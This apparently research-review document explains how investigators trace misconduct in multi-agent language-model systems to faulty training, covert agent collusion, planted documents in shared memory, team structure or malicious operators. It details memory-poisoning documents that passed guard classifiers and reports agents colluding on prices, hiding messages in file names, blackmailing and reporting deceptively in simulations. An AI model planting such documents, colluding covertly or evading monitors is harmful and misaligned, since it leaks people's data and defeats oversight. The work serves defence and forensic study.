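# Root causes and detectability of misconduct in multi-agent language-model systems

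## Misconduct in systems of AI agents and its possible sources

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that affect one another through messages, shared files, shared memory or a common environment. Companies use such systems to write software, handle customers' questions and process documents. Misconduct in such a system means harmful or rule-breaking behaviour, whatever its cause and whether or not any agent intended it. The cause matters because the same bad output can come from a fault in a model, a hidden arrangement between agents, a planted document or how the group is organised, and fixing the wrong one leaves the harm in place.

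*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented company in which three agents prepare the financial reports. One agent pulls customer records from a database, another summarises regulatory trends, and the third writes the report for the board. One quarter, the compliance team finds raw customer numbers in the board's summaries, a breach of the company's data rules and of Article 5 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Staff take the usual steps of probing the model with adversarial prompts (red-teaming), studying its internal attention patterns and retraining it. The customer numbers disappear but return one reporting cycle later, and the same happens after another retraining.

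The cause is a document that someone uploaded three months earlier to the knowledge store all three agents consult. It looks like a compliance policy under section 302 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. At every cycle the agents find it, take it for company policy and include the number. Nothing is wrong with the model, and retraining it leaves the document in place. The scenario does not explain why retraining should help even for one cycle, so an investigator should not treat a brief improvement as a distinguishing sign of this cause. Although the scenario is hypothetical, Ahad and colleagues reproduced the leak by planting documents in a three-agent pipeline they built.

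### The parts of a multi-agent system

An agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning how to make progress, acting through a tool, and observing the outcome. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as database queries, and feeds the results back. Several agents can run on the same model, but each behaves as a separate entity because it has its own context, the text it is currently working from.

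Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job into pieces and assigns them to other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied software teams in which a project-manager agent divided each task into eight subtasks and gave one to each of eight coding agents. The coding agents had no direct links to one another, and no agent could see another's reasoning or conversation history. Agents could communicate only through message channels or files in a shared directory, so a full record of messages and files in such a system contains everything that one agent could have learned from another.

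Shared memory is a store of documents or notes that several agents read and write and that outlasts a session. Agents usually consult it through retrieval, in which software represents each document as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, finds the documents closest to the agent's query, and adds their text to the agent's context. The pipeline of Ahad and colleagues fetched three documents per query and wrote each session's outputs back into the store, where the next session could use them as sources. The store did not record provenance (who wrote a document and how it got there). According to Ahad and colleagues, this is the default in LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, three frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

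A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Reinforcement learning trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make behaviour that earns a reward more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### Where the fault can lie

Ahad and colleagues distinguish three paths to misconduct by where the fault lies. The fault is in the model's weights when it comes from training, in a channel between agents when it comes from secret coordination, and in the agents' shared memory when it comes from memory poisoning.

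A fault learned in training stays with the model in every system that uses it. Such a fault can come from reward hacking, when a model in training finds a way to earn reward that its designers did not intend. Ahad and colleagues call all misconduct learned in training "emergent misalignment" and point to experiments by Lynch and colleagues, in which leading models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail, unauthorised data access and deceptive reporting without explicit training to do so. Other researchers use the term more narrowly, so "learned in training" is a safer phrase for the broad category. The term comes from work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers have since produced the effect with reinforcement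 learning too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) apply the term only when fine-tuning increases misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training domain, the bad content also lies outside that domain, and the change is not mere loss of ability. By this definition, a model that prints customer numbers because its training reports contained them has a fault from training but not emergent misalignment, since the behaviour never left the training domain.

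Secret coordination means that agents act jointly through communication that their overseers cannot see or have not sanctioned. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), which Ahad and colleagues cite for this path, studies agents that use steganography, the hiding of a message inside content that looks ordinary. Its explanation of why agents might do this does not require an intent to deceive. An agent's objective is written as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* measures success at the main goal, such as the return on a portfolio, and *h* measures respect for the conditions attached to it, such as not committing fraud. If collusion raises *g* whether it is open or secret, and *h* falls only when overseers catch the agents colluding, then secret collusion scores higher than honest work. Training that pushes towards a high *J* therefore pushes towards secrecy. The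 argument assumes that secret collusion is never caught, and a good enough detector would change the result. Agents can also coordinate unnoticed without steganography. For example, OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026 left one another messages in file names.

According to Ahad and colleagues, an attacker can poison the agents' memory with only permission to upload a document and enough knowledge of the field to write plausible policy language. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of the agents' exact queries. The agents then follow the document as they are supposed to follow company policy. Ahad and colleagues call this path "induced misalignment", an awkward term because, as they stress, the model is not misaligned.

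Their scheme is inconsistent about whether an audit of the model can detect secret coordination. In their summary they treat it as detectable, but in their discussion of earlier research they treat it as undetectable because the signal is in the channel. The second position fits the logic of the scheme better.

More importantly, all three paths place the fault in a component (a model, a channel or a document), but a system can also misbehave because of how its members divide the work and what each one stands to gain. Srinivasan and colleagues asked single agents and nine-agent teams to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, the difference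 was about one point. The agents in each team shared a goal, and none had an adversarial role. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which agents kept to their own subtasks and none took responsibility for the safety of the whole program. Shen and colleagues had already reported in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) that organisations of agents scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics.

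Incentives can also lead to misconduct. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each seeking its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. An investigator who found and closed the back-channel would have uncovered real secret coordination but would not have ended the price-fixing.

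Finally, agents may cause harm because a human directs them to. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company designated GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Its operators used Anthropic's model Claude as an orchestrator that split each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking credentials, and passed them to sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets and approved the major steps. The harmful intent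 came from the operators' instructions rather than from the model, the store or the team's design.

Any of these sources could lead to the board seeing a customer number. The routes below are illustrations, except for the planted document, which is a reported case.

| Source | Where it resides | How the customer number reaches the report |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model weights | Reports with full customer detail earned more reward in training, and the model still writes them that way |
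| Secret coordination | Channel between agents | Two agents agree, in messages that look routine, to keep the numbers in because detailed reports score better |
| Poisoned memory | Shared store | A planted policy document leads the agents to include the number |
| Group structure and incentives | Division of tasks, goals and rewards | The data agent supplies whole records, the reporting agent copies what it receives, and nobody has the job of checking the finished report |
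| Malicious operator | Instructions from outside | An employee orders a customer extract from one agent and an appendix from another, and each request looks normal |

The board would see the same page whatever the cause, and Ahad and colleagues offer a proof that session logs alone cannot distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. Causes can also combine. A planted policy works only if training has made the model defer to official-looking documents, and it does more damage when no agent on the team checks the result. Naming a cause therefore means identifying a change that would have prevented the outcome, and sometimes there is more than one.

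### Earlier classifications

Researchers were classifying the failures of multi-agent systems well before these cases. Manheim (2019) treated them as consequences of optimising a model's objective too hard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most extensive scheme, which classifies failures by the agents' goals and how their designers want them to behave. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, conflict when agents with different goals fail to work together, and collusion when agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where they should compete. Seven risk factors can cause these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that appear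 only in the group) and weaknesses in security.

One of the experiments shows that agents can fail together even when each follows its own rules correctly. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

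The scheme of Hammond and colleagues overlaps less with that of Ahad and colleagues than one might expect. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, and they give alignment as an example, so most faults from training fall outside their scope. Their scheme is strongest on group structure and incentives, which Ahad and colleagues omit. The two differ because they serve different purposes. A classification by goals helps designers foresee what might go wrong, whereas someone investigating harm that has already happened needs to know where to look for its cause.

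Later events have confirmed several of the warnings. Hammond and colleagues had cited a study in which Jones and colleagues split the task of generating vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. GTG-1002 likewise split harmful work, but among copies of a single model. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) adds the Hugging Face intrusion and a UK AI Security Institute test in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. Anderson works for the foundation that published the 2025 report and so has some interest in showing that it was right, but GTG-1002 closely matches the report's warning.

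### Cause, visibility and responsibility

Reid and colleagues separate three questions that people tend to ask together after an incident: what caused the behaviour, whether anyone could have seen it, and who should act. They use "attribution" to mean assigning causal responsibility to agents and to the people or organisations behind them, and "oversight" to mean keeping agents' activity visible and legible enough for humans to step in. For each type of failure, they then ask who could address it.

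In the board-report case, the cause is the document. Someone could have found it, because it was stored in plain text and the agents' chain of thought cited it as authority in most of the experimental runs. Safety filters screened the document on upload and retrieval, and also screened the finished report, but the document read like ordinary policy and the filters did not cover the agents' reasoning. Whoever controls uploads to the store should act, which probably means the company and not the model's developer. If the store belonged to a supplier, the company might know the cause and still be unable to remove it. Reid and colleagues expect this to become more common as agents work across organisational boundaries, where no single organisation has authority over the whole system.

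In the GTG-1002 campaign, the misconduct was caused by a group of human operators. A reviewer looking at a single sub-agent's task would have found little to object to, but the sustained pattern of activity exposed the campaign. Anthropic could ban the accounts, warn the affected organisations and inform the authorities, but it could not reach the operators.

There may be no good answer to the question of which agent was to blame in the sepsis program. Reid and colleagues note that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour appears only when the agents interact. The cause can still be investigated, since a single agent on the same model did far better, and the person who designed the team can change its design. Legal responsibility is harder to settle. As Hammond and colleagues point out, liability often depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care,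 and if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, possibly neither is liable.

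## Securing the evidence and separating the causes

To find the change that would have prevented an incident, an investigator has to test candidate changes on the system as it was at the time. The usual first responses destroy that version of the system. Retraining replaces the model, and cleaning the shared memory removes documents that might explain the behaviour. Leaving the agents running also alters the evidence. In the pipeline of Ahad and colleagues, each session's outputs went back into shared memory, so after a few sessions it would also contain reports that followed the planted policy.

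Stopping the harm still comes before preserving the evidence. An operator can usually do both by holding back the system's outputs or suspending its permission to act while someone copies the evidence.

### What to preserve

Shared memory is the most urgent evidence to secure, because agents keep writing to it. A useful snapshot contains the documents, the numerical index used for retrieval, and any record of who added each document and when. The common frameworks do not record this information by default, so investigators may have to reconstruct it from upload logs and account records, which a company may delete on a schedule. A backup from before the trouble began is also worth keeping, because it can later serve as the clean memory in a comparison.

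The messages between agents and the full text each agent received also matter, but many logs keep only what the agents wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded the input and output of every step, the tool calls, each agent's prompts and the system's own code. An AI agent identified the step responsible for the failure in 30% of cases when it could search these full records, and in 17% without the inputs and the information about the system.

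Chen and colleagues captured the traffic with software that sat between the agents and the model, without changing the agents. Similarly, the tool or the network around it needs to record tool calls, because an agent that can write to its own transcript can alter it.

Chains of thought are easy to lose. In the experiments of Ahad and colleagues, the main model's reasoning was in a separate field from its answer. That reasoning cited the planted policy as its authority in 59 of 65 cases, which a log of answers alone would have missed. Asking the agent afterwards why it acted is a poor substitute for saving its reasoning. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that the system may give a fluent explanation that does not name the document or tool result behind the action, and that operators may then retrain the model when they need to quarantine memory.

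The investigator needs the exact model version and its settings, including the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A company that runs its own model can keep the weights, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to keep the version available and to serve the version it names. Zhu and Pu (2026) dropped GLM-5.2 from *TelemetrySuffBench* because the service returned inconsistent model identities across requests.

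The same study gives the most direct evidence on which log fields matter. Zhu and Pu simulated workflows that had to update one record, such as a ticket or an order, and planted a reference to the wrong record at one of nine components. Later steps worked correctly on the wrong record until a final check found the mismatch. Five language models had to say whether a run had failed and which step had introduced the fault. Given the full log, they named the right step in 34% to 97% of the 216 faulty runs, depending on the model. Given only the generic fields of OpenTelemetry, a standard for software logs, they still detected failures almost perfectly. But they found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases, and nearly all their answers pointed to the visible symptom instead.

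Removing the content of the agents' decisions cut accuracy to zero for every model, and removing provenance lowered it by 19 to 80 percentage points. These faults are synthetic and mostly of one kind, so the exact figures will not carry over to other systems. Accuracy will probably still fall in those systems, since the models also scored zero on Chen and colleagues' real failures after Zhu and Pu redacted the content. A dashboard that reliably shows that something went wrong may therefore contain almost no information about where it began.

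### What logs alone cannot settle

Even good logs cannot show that a pipeline is poisoned rather than misaligned, according to a theorem by Ahad and colleagues. In a poisoned pipeline, the model is sound but shared memory contains a planted document. In a misaligned pipeline, memory is clean but the model has learned in training to include the customer number. The theorem is that any sequence of session logs from a poisoned pipeline could also have come from some misaligned pipeline. Ahad and colleagues conclude that no audit of the model can tell the two apart.

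The proof constructs the misaligned pipeline by taking the poisoned one and replacing the planted document with harmless filler that ranks the same in retrieval. It assumes that training has made the agents include the number exactly as often as the document made them include it. The outputs then match, and the safety filters return "safe" in both pipelines, so an auditor who sees only outputs and filter verdicts cannot tell the two apart.

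The argument has a gap because the appendix defines a session log as including the text that agents retrieved, and that text differs between the pipelines. Ahad and colleagues reply that no field in the log marks the policy as suspicious. This is true of the filter verdicts, but a person reading the policy could ask why it requires customer numbers. The theorem holds for logs that omit the retrieved text and the reasoning about it, because training could in principle produce any pattern of outputs that a document can produce.

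Its claim about red-teaming is also too broad. Testing without the store would expose a model that leaks identifiers everywhere. But a model may have learned to leak them only within the pipeline, and it would then pass the same test as a sound model, so passing doesn't show that the model is sound.

*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) gives a more general bound. Suppose two causes are equally likely beforehand, and the distributions of observations they produce differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Anyone choosing between the causes from those observations will be wrong with probability at least (1 − ε)/2. This minimum error is 50% for identical distributions and 40% for ε = 0.2.

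Both results apply to an investigator who only observes the system. One who can also rerun it with clean memory can tell the two causes apart, because the poisoned pipeline stops leaking while the misaligned pipeline continues. Ahad and colleagues use the same approach in their detection method, which removes memory entries one at a time. The theorem does not cover secret coordination, so channels need a separate test.

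Language models acting as investigators often name a cause when the evidence does not support one. Zhu and Pu gave five models pairs of identical logs produced by faults at different steps, and told the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. An instruction to rule out rival origins before answering reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude Opus 5, but did not change it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. A confident diagnosis from an AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked that the reviewer can decline to answer.

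### The test on 64 poisoned cases

Ahad and colleagues also tried diagnostic methods from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) on 64 cases in which a planted document had caused confirmed harm. In each method, a language model reads the log. The all-at-once method gives the model the whole log. The step-by-step method gives it one step at a time and stops at the first apparent mistake. In binary search, the model judges which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half.

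| Method | Verdicts on 64 cases of memory poisoning |
|---|---|
| All-at-once | 32 "memory", 32 "model" |
| Binary search | 64 "model misalignment" |
| Step-by-step | 64 "memory ambiguous" |

The paper's abstract says that the attribution system confidently attributed all 64 failures to the model, but this is true only of binary search. The paper also renames binary search "log-counterfactual", which might suggest that a rerun failed to find the cause, although the method only reads the log.

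Ahad and colleagues compare these results with a baseline of 53.5%, the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported on ordinary failures, but that figure comes from a different test. It is how often GPT-4o, given the whole log, named the responsible *agent*, averaged over two kinds of system and over trials in which it was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task. Random guessing would have scored 29% on one kind of system and 12% on the other. The 64 cases instead required a choice between sources such as "model" and "memory", so the baseline is a poor guide to what score to expect on them. The p-value that Ahad and colleagues report, 5.21 × 10⁻²², has the same problem because it is (1 − 0.535)⁶⁴, the chance that a method with 53.5% accuracy would be wrong 64 times in a row.

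The test also lacks controls. All 64 cases had the same true cause, so a method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100%. Without cases in which the model was at fault, nobody can tell whether the 32 correct answers reflect any skill. The experiment still shows that a plausible method of reading logs can be wrong every time on this kind of attack, so such a reading alone doesn't justify retraining a model.

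### Tools that name an agent and a step

Zhang and colleagues started a line of research called automated failure attribution. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each failure with its decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The correction leaves earlier steps unchanged, and later steps adjust to it. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours labelling and was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

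Accuracy has risen quickly since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used, marks the steps that may break the task's requirements, and traces their effects forward before choosing the decisive error. The table gives each study's best result, and the two figures for Zhang and colleagues come from different methods.

| Study | Failures | Correct agent | Exact step |
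|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | Their own 220 runs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs and reruns | Their own 220 runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The result in the last row needs some caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, Who&When Pro consists of 12,326 failed runs made by injecting one error into a successful run and keeping only the cases where the outcome changed. The cause is therefore known, but the injection can leave clues to its location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of the benchmark's systems, the agents' recorded reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Choosing the last step with any reasoning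 was correct 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read the runs. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels reached at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without such fine-tuning lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues did not train on the labels, so their result does not necessarily depend on this cue.

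A different benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with natural ones. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural ones. Scores on natural failures are the better guide for an investigator, and the best tools still miss the exact step in about half of those failures.

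A more basic limit here is that these tools identify an agent and a step, but not a source. In the board-report case, correcting the action of the agent that wrote the customer number would have prevented the leak, whatever its source. The answer "the reporting agent, at step 14" would therefore be correct by the benchmark's definition but would leave all five possible sources open.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to bridging this gap, because its method checks whether each agent used its sources faithfully. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but an agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. The error starts with that agent, and later agents inherit it. On 1,228 failed runs, the method improved step accuracy by 2.2 to 11.1 points over giving the model the whole log at once. Nobody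 has tested it on planted policies, but in the case of the board report it should find that the agent followed its source faithfully, which would lead the investigator to examine the source.

### Rerunning the system with components changed

A counterfactual rerun runs the system again with one component changed, to see whether the misconduct persists. Recent tools apply this method to single steps. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, re-executes everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if any of several replacements makes the run succeed. *DoVer* (2025) uses interventions to test hypotheses drawn from the log. To separate the sources of misconduct, the investigator has to change larger parts of the system, and in combination.

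Suppose a pipeline leaks customer numbers in most sessions. The investigator restores the snapshot in an isolated copy and runs the same reporting task 20 times in each of four conditions. Each condition combines either the original model or another model with either the original memory or a clean memory. The table shows how many runs in each condition had a leak, using invented counts.

| Original model, original memory | Original model, clean memory | Other model, original memory | Other model, clean memory | Likely source |
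|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 16 | 0 | Memory |
| 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 | Model |
| 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The combination of model and memory |
| 18 | 17 | 16 | 0 | Model and memory, each sufficient alone |
| 18 | 17 | 16 | 17 | Something that all four conditions share |

Suppose leaks are counted under four conditions, in this order: nothing changed, only the memory cleaned, only the model changed, and both changed. If the counts are 18, 1, 16 and 0, cleaning the memory nearly ends the leaks with either model, and changing the model makes little difference. If they are 18, 17, 1 and 0, the leaks depend on the model. If they are 18, 1, 1 and 0, the leaks require both the original model and the original memory, as when only the original model follows a policy planted in the memory, so either change nearly stops them.

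The fourth row shows why all four conditions are necessary. An investigator who changed one thing at a time would see 17 leaks with clean memory and 16 with the other model, and might conclude that neither the memory nor the original model was a cause. The investigator needs the condition that changes both to see that either one was enough to cause the leak. In the last row, the source is probably the channels, the group's structure or the instructions.

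Ahad and colleagues in effect filled in the first row with real data. They tested five models from different developers with and without the planted documents in memory. The documents raised the share of queries that produced a prohibited identifier by 51 to 69 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the effect appeared in all five models, it is hard to attribute to any one of them.

Twenty runs per condition are enough to identify a cause when the difference is this large. If clean memory made no difference, a split as uneven as 18 against 1 would arise by chance less than once in ten million experiments. Twenty runs are too few, however, to show that a repaired system is safe. Zero leaks in 20 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 14% (a one-sided 95% upper bound), because a system that leaks in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of 20 clean runs in a row (0.86²⁰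 ≈ 0.05). The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so it takes about 60 clean runs to push it below 5% and about 300 to push it below 1%.

The choice of replacement memory and model affects what the result means. An empty document store is a poor replacement for the suspect memory, because agents without their normal documents may fail to write any report, which would prevent the leak whatever its cause. A better replacement is a backup from before the incident, or a copy in which neutral text of similar length replaces the suspect documents. An earlier version of the model from the same developer isolates the effect of recent training but may share an older fault. A model from a different developer is less likely to share the fault but may also differ in ability.

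*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a working precedent for changing two things at once. The software protects agents from instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other retrieved text. After a tool returns such text and before the agent acts on it, the software restores a snapshot and reruns the decision under four conditions, varying the user's request and the retrieved text without executing any real tool calls. If the proposed action depends on the retrieved text, the software sanitises the text and lets the agent continue. In tests with three models, no attack succeeded, and the false alarm rate (the share of innocent cases flagged) was 2% to 5%. Varying the request can also help detect a malicious operator. If the leak stops when a neutral request replaces the original one, there is reason to examine the instructions more closely.

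The same design extends to the other sources. An investigator can test for coordination by switching the channels between agents on and off, and test the effect of the group by giving the whole job to one agent. Testing every combination takes 12 conditions, because each pairing of two models and two memory settings is tested with three arrangements: a team with channels, a team without them, and one agent. Four factors with two settings each would normally give 16, but a single agent has nobody to communicate with. At 20 runs per condition, the full test takes 240 runs. An investigator can usually begin with the unchanged system and each of the four changes on its own, which takes 100 runs, and add combinations where the results are unclear.

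An investigator who switches off the agents' communication channels has to include indirect ones, such as the public listings board in Anthropic's pricing game. Switching channels off can stop the team from finishing its work, so the investigator should count completed tasks as well as violations.

### How reruns can mislead

The same system can behave differently when a run is repeated. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, because of rounding in their arithmetic and the way providers batch requests. A single rerun therefore proves little, and the *CausalFlow* rule that one rescued run is enough to establish responsibility will sometimes assign it by chance. Ahad and colleagues ran each condition three times and took the majority result, which detects large effects but can miss partial ones. If removing a document lowered the leak rate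 from 90% to 40%, at least two of three reruns would be clean about 65% of the time, and the leak would then be wrongly recorded as eliminated.

Comparisons are also of little use unless the unchanged system reproduces the misconduct. A leak that happens once in a thousand sessions will probably not appear in 20 runs under any condition. The investigator then needs to do far more runs or restart from a point just before the harmful act. Shah points out that restarting midway can make an irrelevant step seem to matter, because redrawing an early step also redraws every random choice after it. Shah therefore locates the cause at the latest step where redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance.

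A model may also notice that it is being tested. Reruns need simulated tools to avoid a second real leak, and these tools may return old dates or suspiciously tidy data. If the original model notices and behaves well, the unchanged condition will show fewer leaks than the live system did, which is a useful warning. It is worse if only the replacement model notices, because its good behaviour then makes the original model look like the cause of the leak. Replaying recorded tool results makes a rerun more realistic, and the models' chains of thought may contain remarks about being tested.

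Misconduct can have two causes that are each sufficient alone, as tests by Ahad and colleagues showed. In three of them, the model gpt-oss-20b kept writing patient identifiers after the researchers had removed the planted document, because it was picking them up from clinical vocabulary that had accumulated in memory. Anyone who took the continued leak as proof that the document was harmless would have left it in place.

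Causes that produce a failure only in combination lead to the opposite error. If two steps must both go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, so testing them one at a time assigns full responsibility to each and counts the harm twice. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages how much each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. In a simulation where two steps both had to go wrong to cause the failure, this method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero to a third step that played no part.

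For the invented counts of 18, 1, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives the model and the memory 0.45 each, which add up to the 90% leak rate. But counts of 18, 17, 16 and 0 give almost the same shares, about 0.48 and 0.43. One repair is enough in the first case, while the second needs both, so investigators should report the four counts as well as the shares.

### Which tests to run first

Several of these tests take little effort. Reading the retrieved documents and the agents' reasoning takes hours and changes nothing in the system. Rerunning a copy with clean memory, or with another model, mostly requires changing the configuration. Retraining can take weeks, and a brief improvement afterwards, like the one in the board-report case, does not show that the model was at fault.

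The order in which an investigator tests possible causes should depend on how long each test takes as well as how likely each cause is. If there is a single cause and each test settles one candidate, the expected total time is lowest when the tests run in descending order of probability divided by time. For example, if the model is at fault with probability 60% and retraining takes 20 days, its ratio is 0.03 per day. If memory is at fault with probability 20% and a memory rerun takes one day, its ratio is 0.2 per day, so memory comes first although it is only a third as likely. Swapping the model in a copy of the system tests much the same suspicion as retraining, in a small fraction of the time.

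Rerunning the system in a copy leaves the original evidence intact, so a mistaken guess about the cause wastes only the runs. An operator who deletes the store or overwrites the model because of a mistaken guess may be unable to test any other explanation. Operators should therefore wait to make permanent changes until the reruns point to a source, and should keep the snapshots after the repair in case the misconduct returns.

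## Tracing misconduct to poisoned shared memory

If a leak stops when the agents run on clean memory, something in the original store was necessary for the leak. The store may hold thousands of documents, and the responsible one probably reads like ordinary policy. The investigator still has to identify that document, learn how it entered the store, and find any text that agents have since copied from it.

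### How an uploaded document comes to count as policy

Ahad and colleagues describe four steps, which they call write, store, retrieve and comply. Someone uploads a document that the filters let through. The memory system indexes it without recording who supplied it, so it treats the document the same as the compliance department's own. In a later session, an agent's query retrieves the document, and the agent follows it as company policy.

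The missing provenance matters most because the agent sees only the rule's text and can't check who wrote it, as an employee could if the same rule came in a stranger's email.

Memory also allows harm to occur long after the attack. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says a user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. The session that caused the harm may then contain no trace of the attacker, so the investigator needs upload and message records from well before the first leak.

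### What the poisoning experiments measured

In the three-agent pipeline of Ahad and colleagues, the shared store held 90 genuine documents. Each test added one planted document and compared the leak rate with the rate for the 90 documents alone. Of the 70 planted documents, 50 concerned finance and 20 health records. Each was designed to make the agents include an identifier, such as an account number or a patient number. Some cited a regulation and named the identifier, while others used vocabulary that matched all three agents' queries, and ten described a procedure without naming any identifier.

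Three annotators who did not know this was a security study rated many of the documents for plausibility and concern. The concern scale, as printed, runs from 1 ("highly concerning") to 5 (no concern), yet documents were kept if they averaged 2.5 or less, which would select the ones that worried the annotators. The scale is probably printed backwards, but the claim that people cannot tell these documents from real policy depends partly on which direction the annotators used.

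The pipeline used four classifiers as safety filters. Ahad and colleagues treat two of them, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, as purpose-built for such threats, and AprielGuard's training covered memory poisoning. Neither flagged any of the 70 documents. The paper's headline figure of 65 out of 70 is the number of documents that passed both classifiers and increased leaks. The other five also passed but did not increase leaks, because the main test model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the identifier even without them. The two general-purpose classifiers did better on the finished reports, where LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% and WildGuard 30%.

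Ahad and colleagues attribute the evasion to the policy language. To test this, they reduced five documents to blunt commands to include the identifier. WildGuard blocked four of the five, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked only one each, so policy language explains little about why these two classifiers failed. All four classifiers caught ten examples modelled on earlier attacks, so they may detect familiar attacks better than unfamiliar ones. A "safe" verdict from such a tool is not a good reason to rule out a document.

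To track the harm over time, the researchers tested the 14 strongest documents with four models for 20 sessions. They measured safety as (1 − *L*(*T*)) / (1 − *L*(0)), where *L*(*T*) is the leak rate at session *T*. For example, if leaks rose from 10% to 83% of queries, safety would be 0.17 / 0.90, or about 19% of its starting level. The average was 19.3% at both session 5 and session 20, while safety in a pipeline with clean memory rose slightly. The printed formula takes *L*(0) from the poisoned pipeline, but *L*(0) is presumably the leak rate before the document was planted, because otherwise a document that caused leaks on every query from the start would make the denominator zero. Because the test used only the strongest documents, 19.3% is close to a worst case.

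The size of the effect also depends on how one counts a leak. A text search found the prohibited identifier in 19% of outputs, but a count that included a language-model judge's verdicts gave 88%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs expressed the identifier in different words. A judge may also count a sentence that discusses identifiers without revealing one. An investigator who needs to know whether customer numbers left the company should search the outputs for the numbers themselves.

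The agents' reasoning is a good place to start looking for the planted document because it usually cited the planted policy, though in six of the 65 cases it did not. Searching the shared memory for the identifier's name is less reliable because the document may not contain it. In five of the ten cases where the document named no identifier, the agent worked out which one to include from the described procedure.

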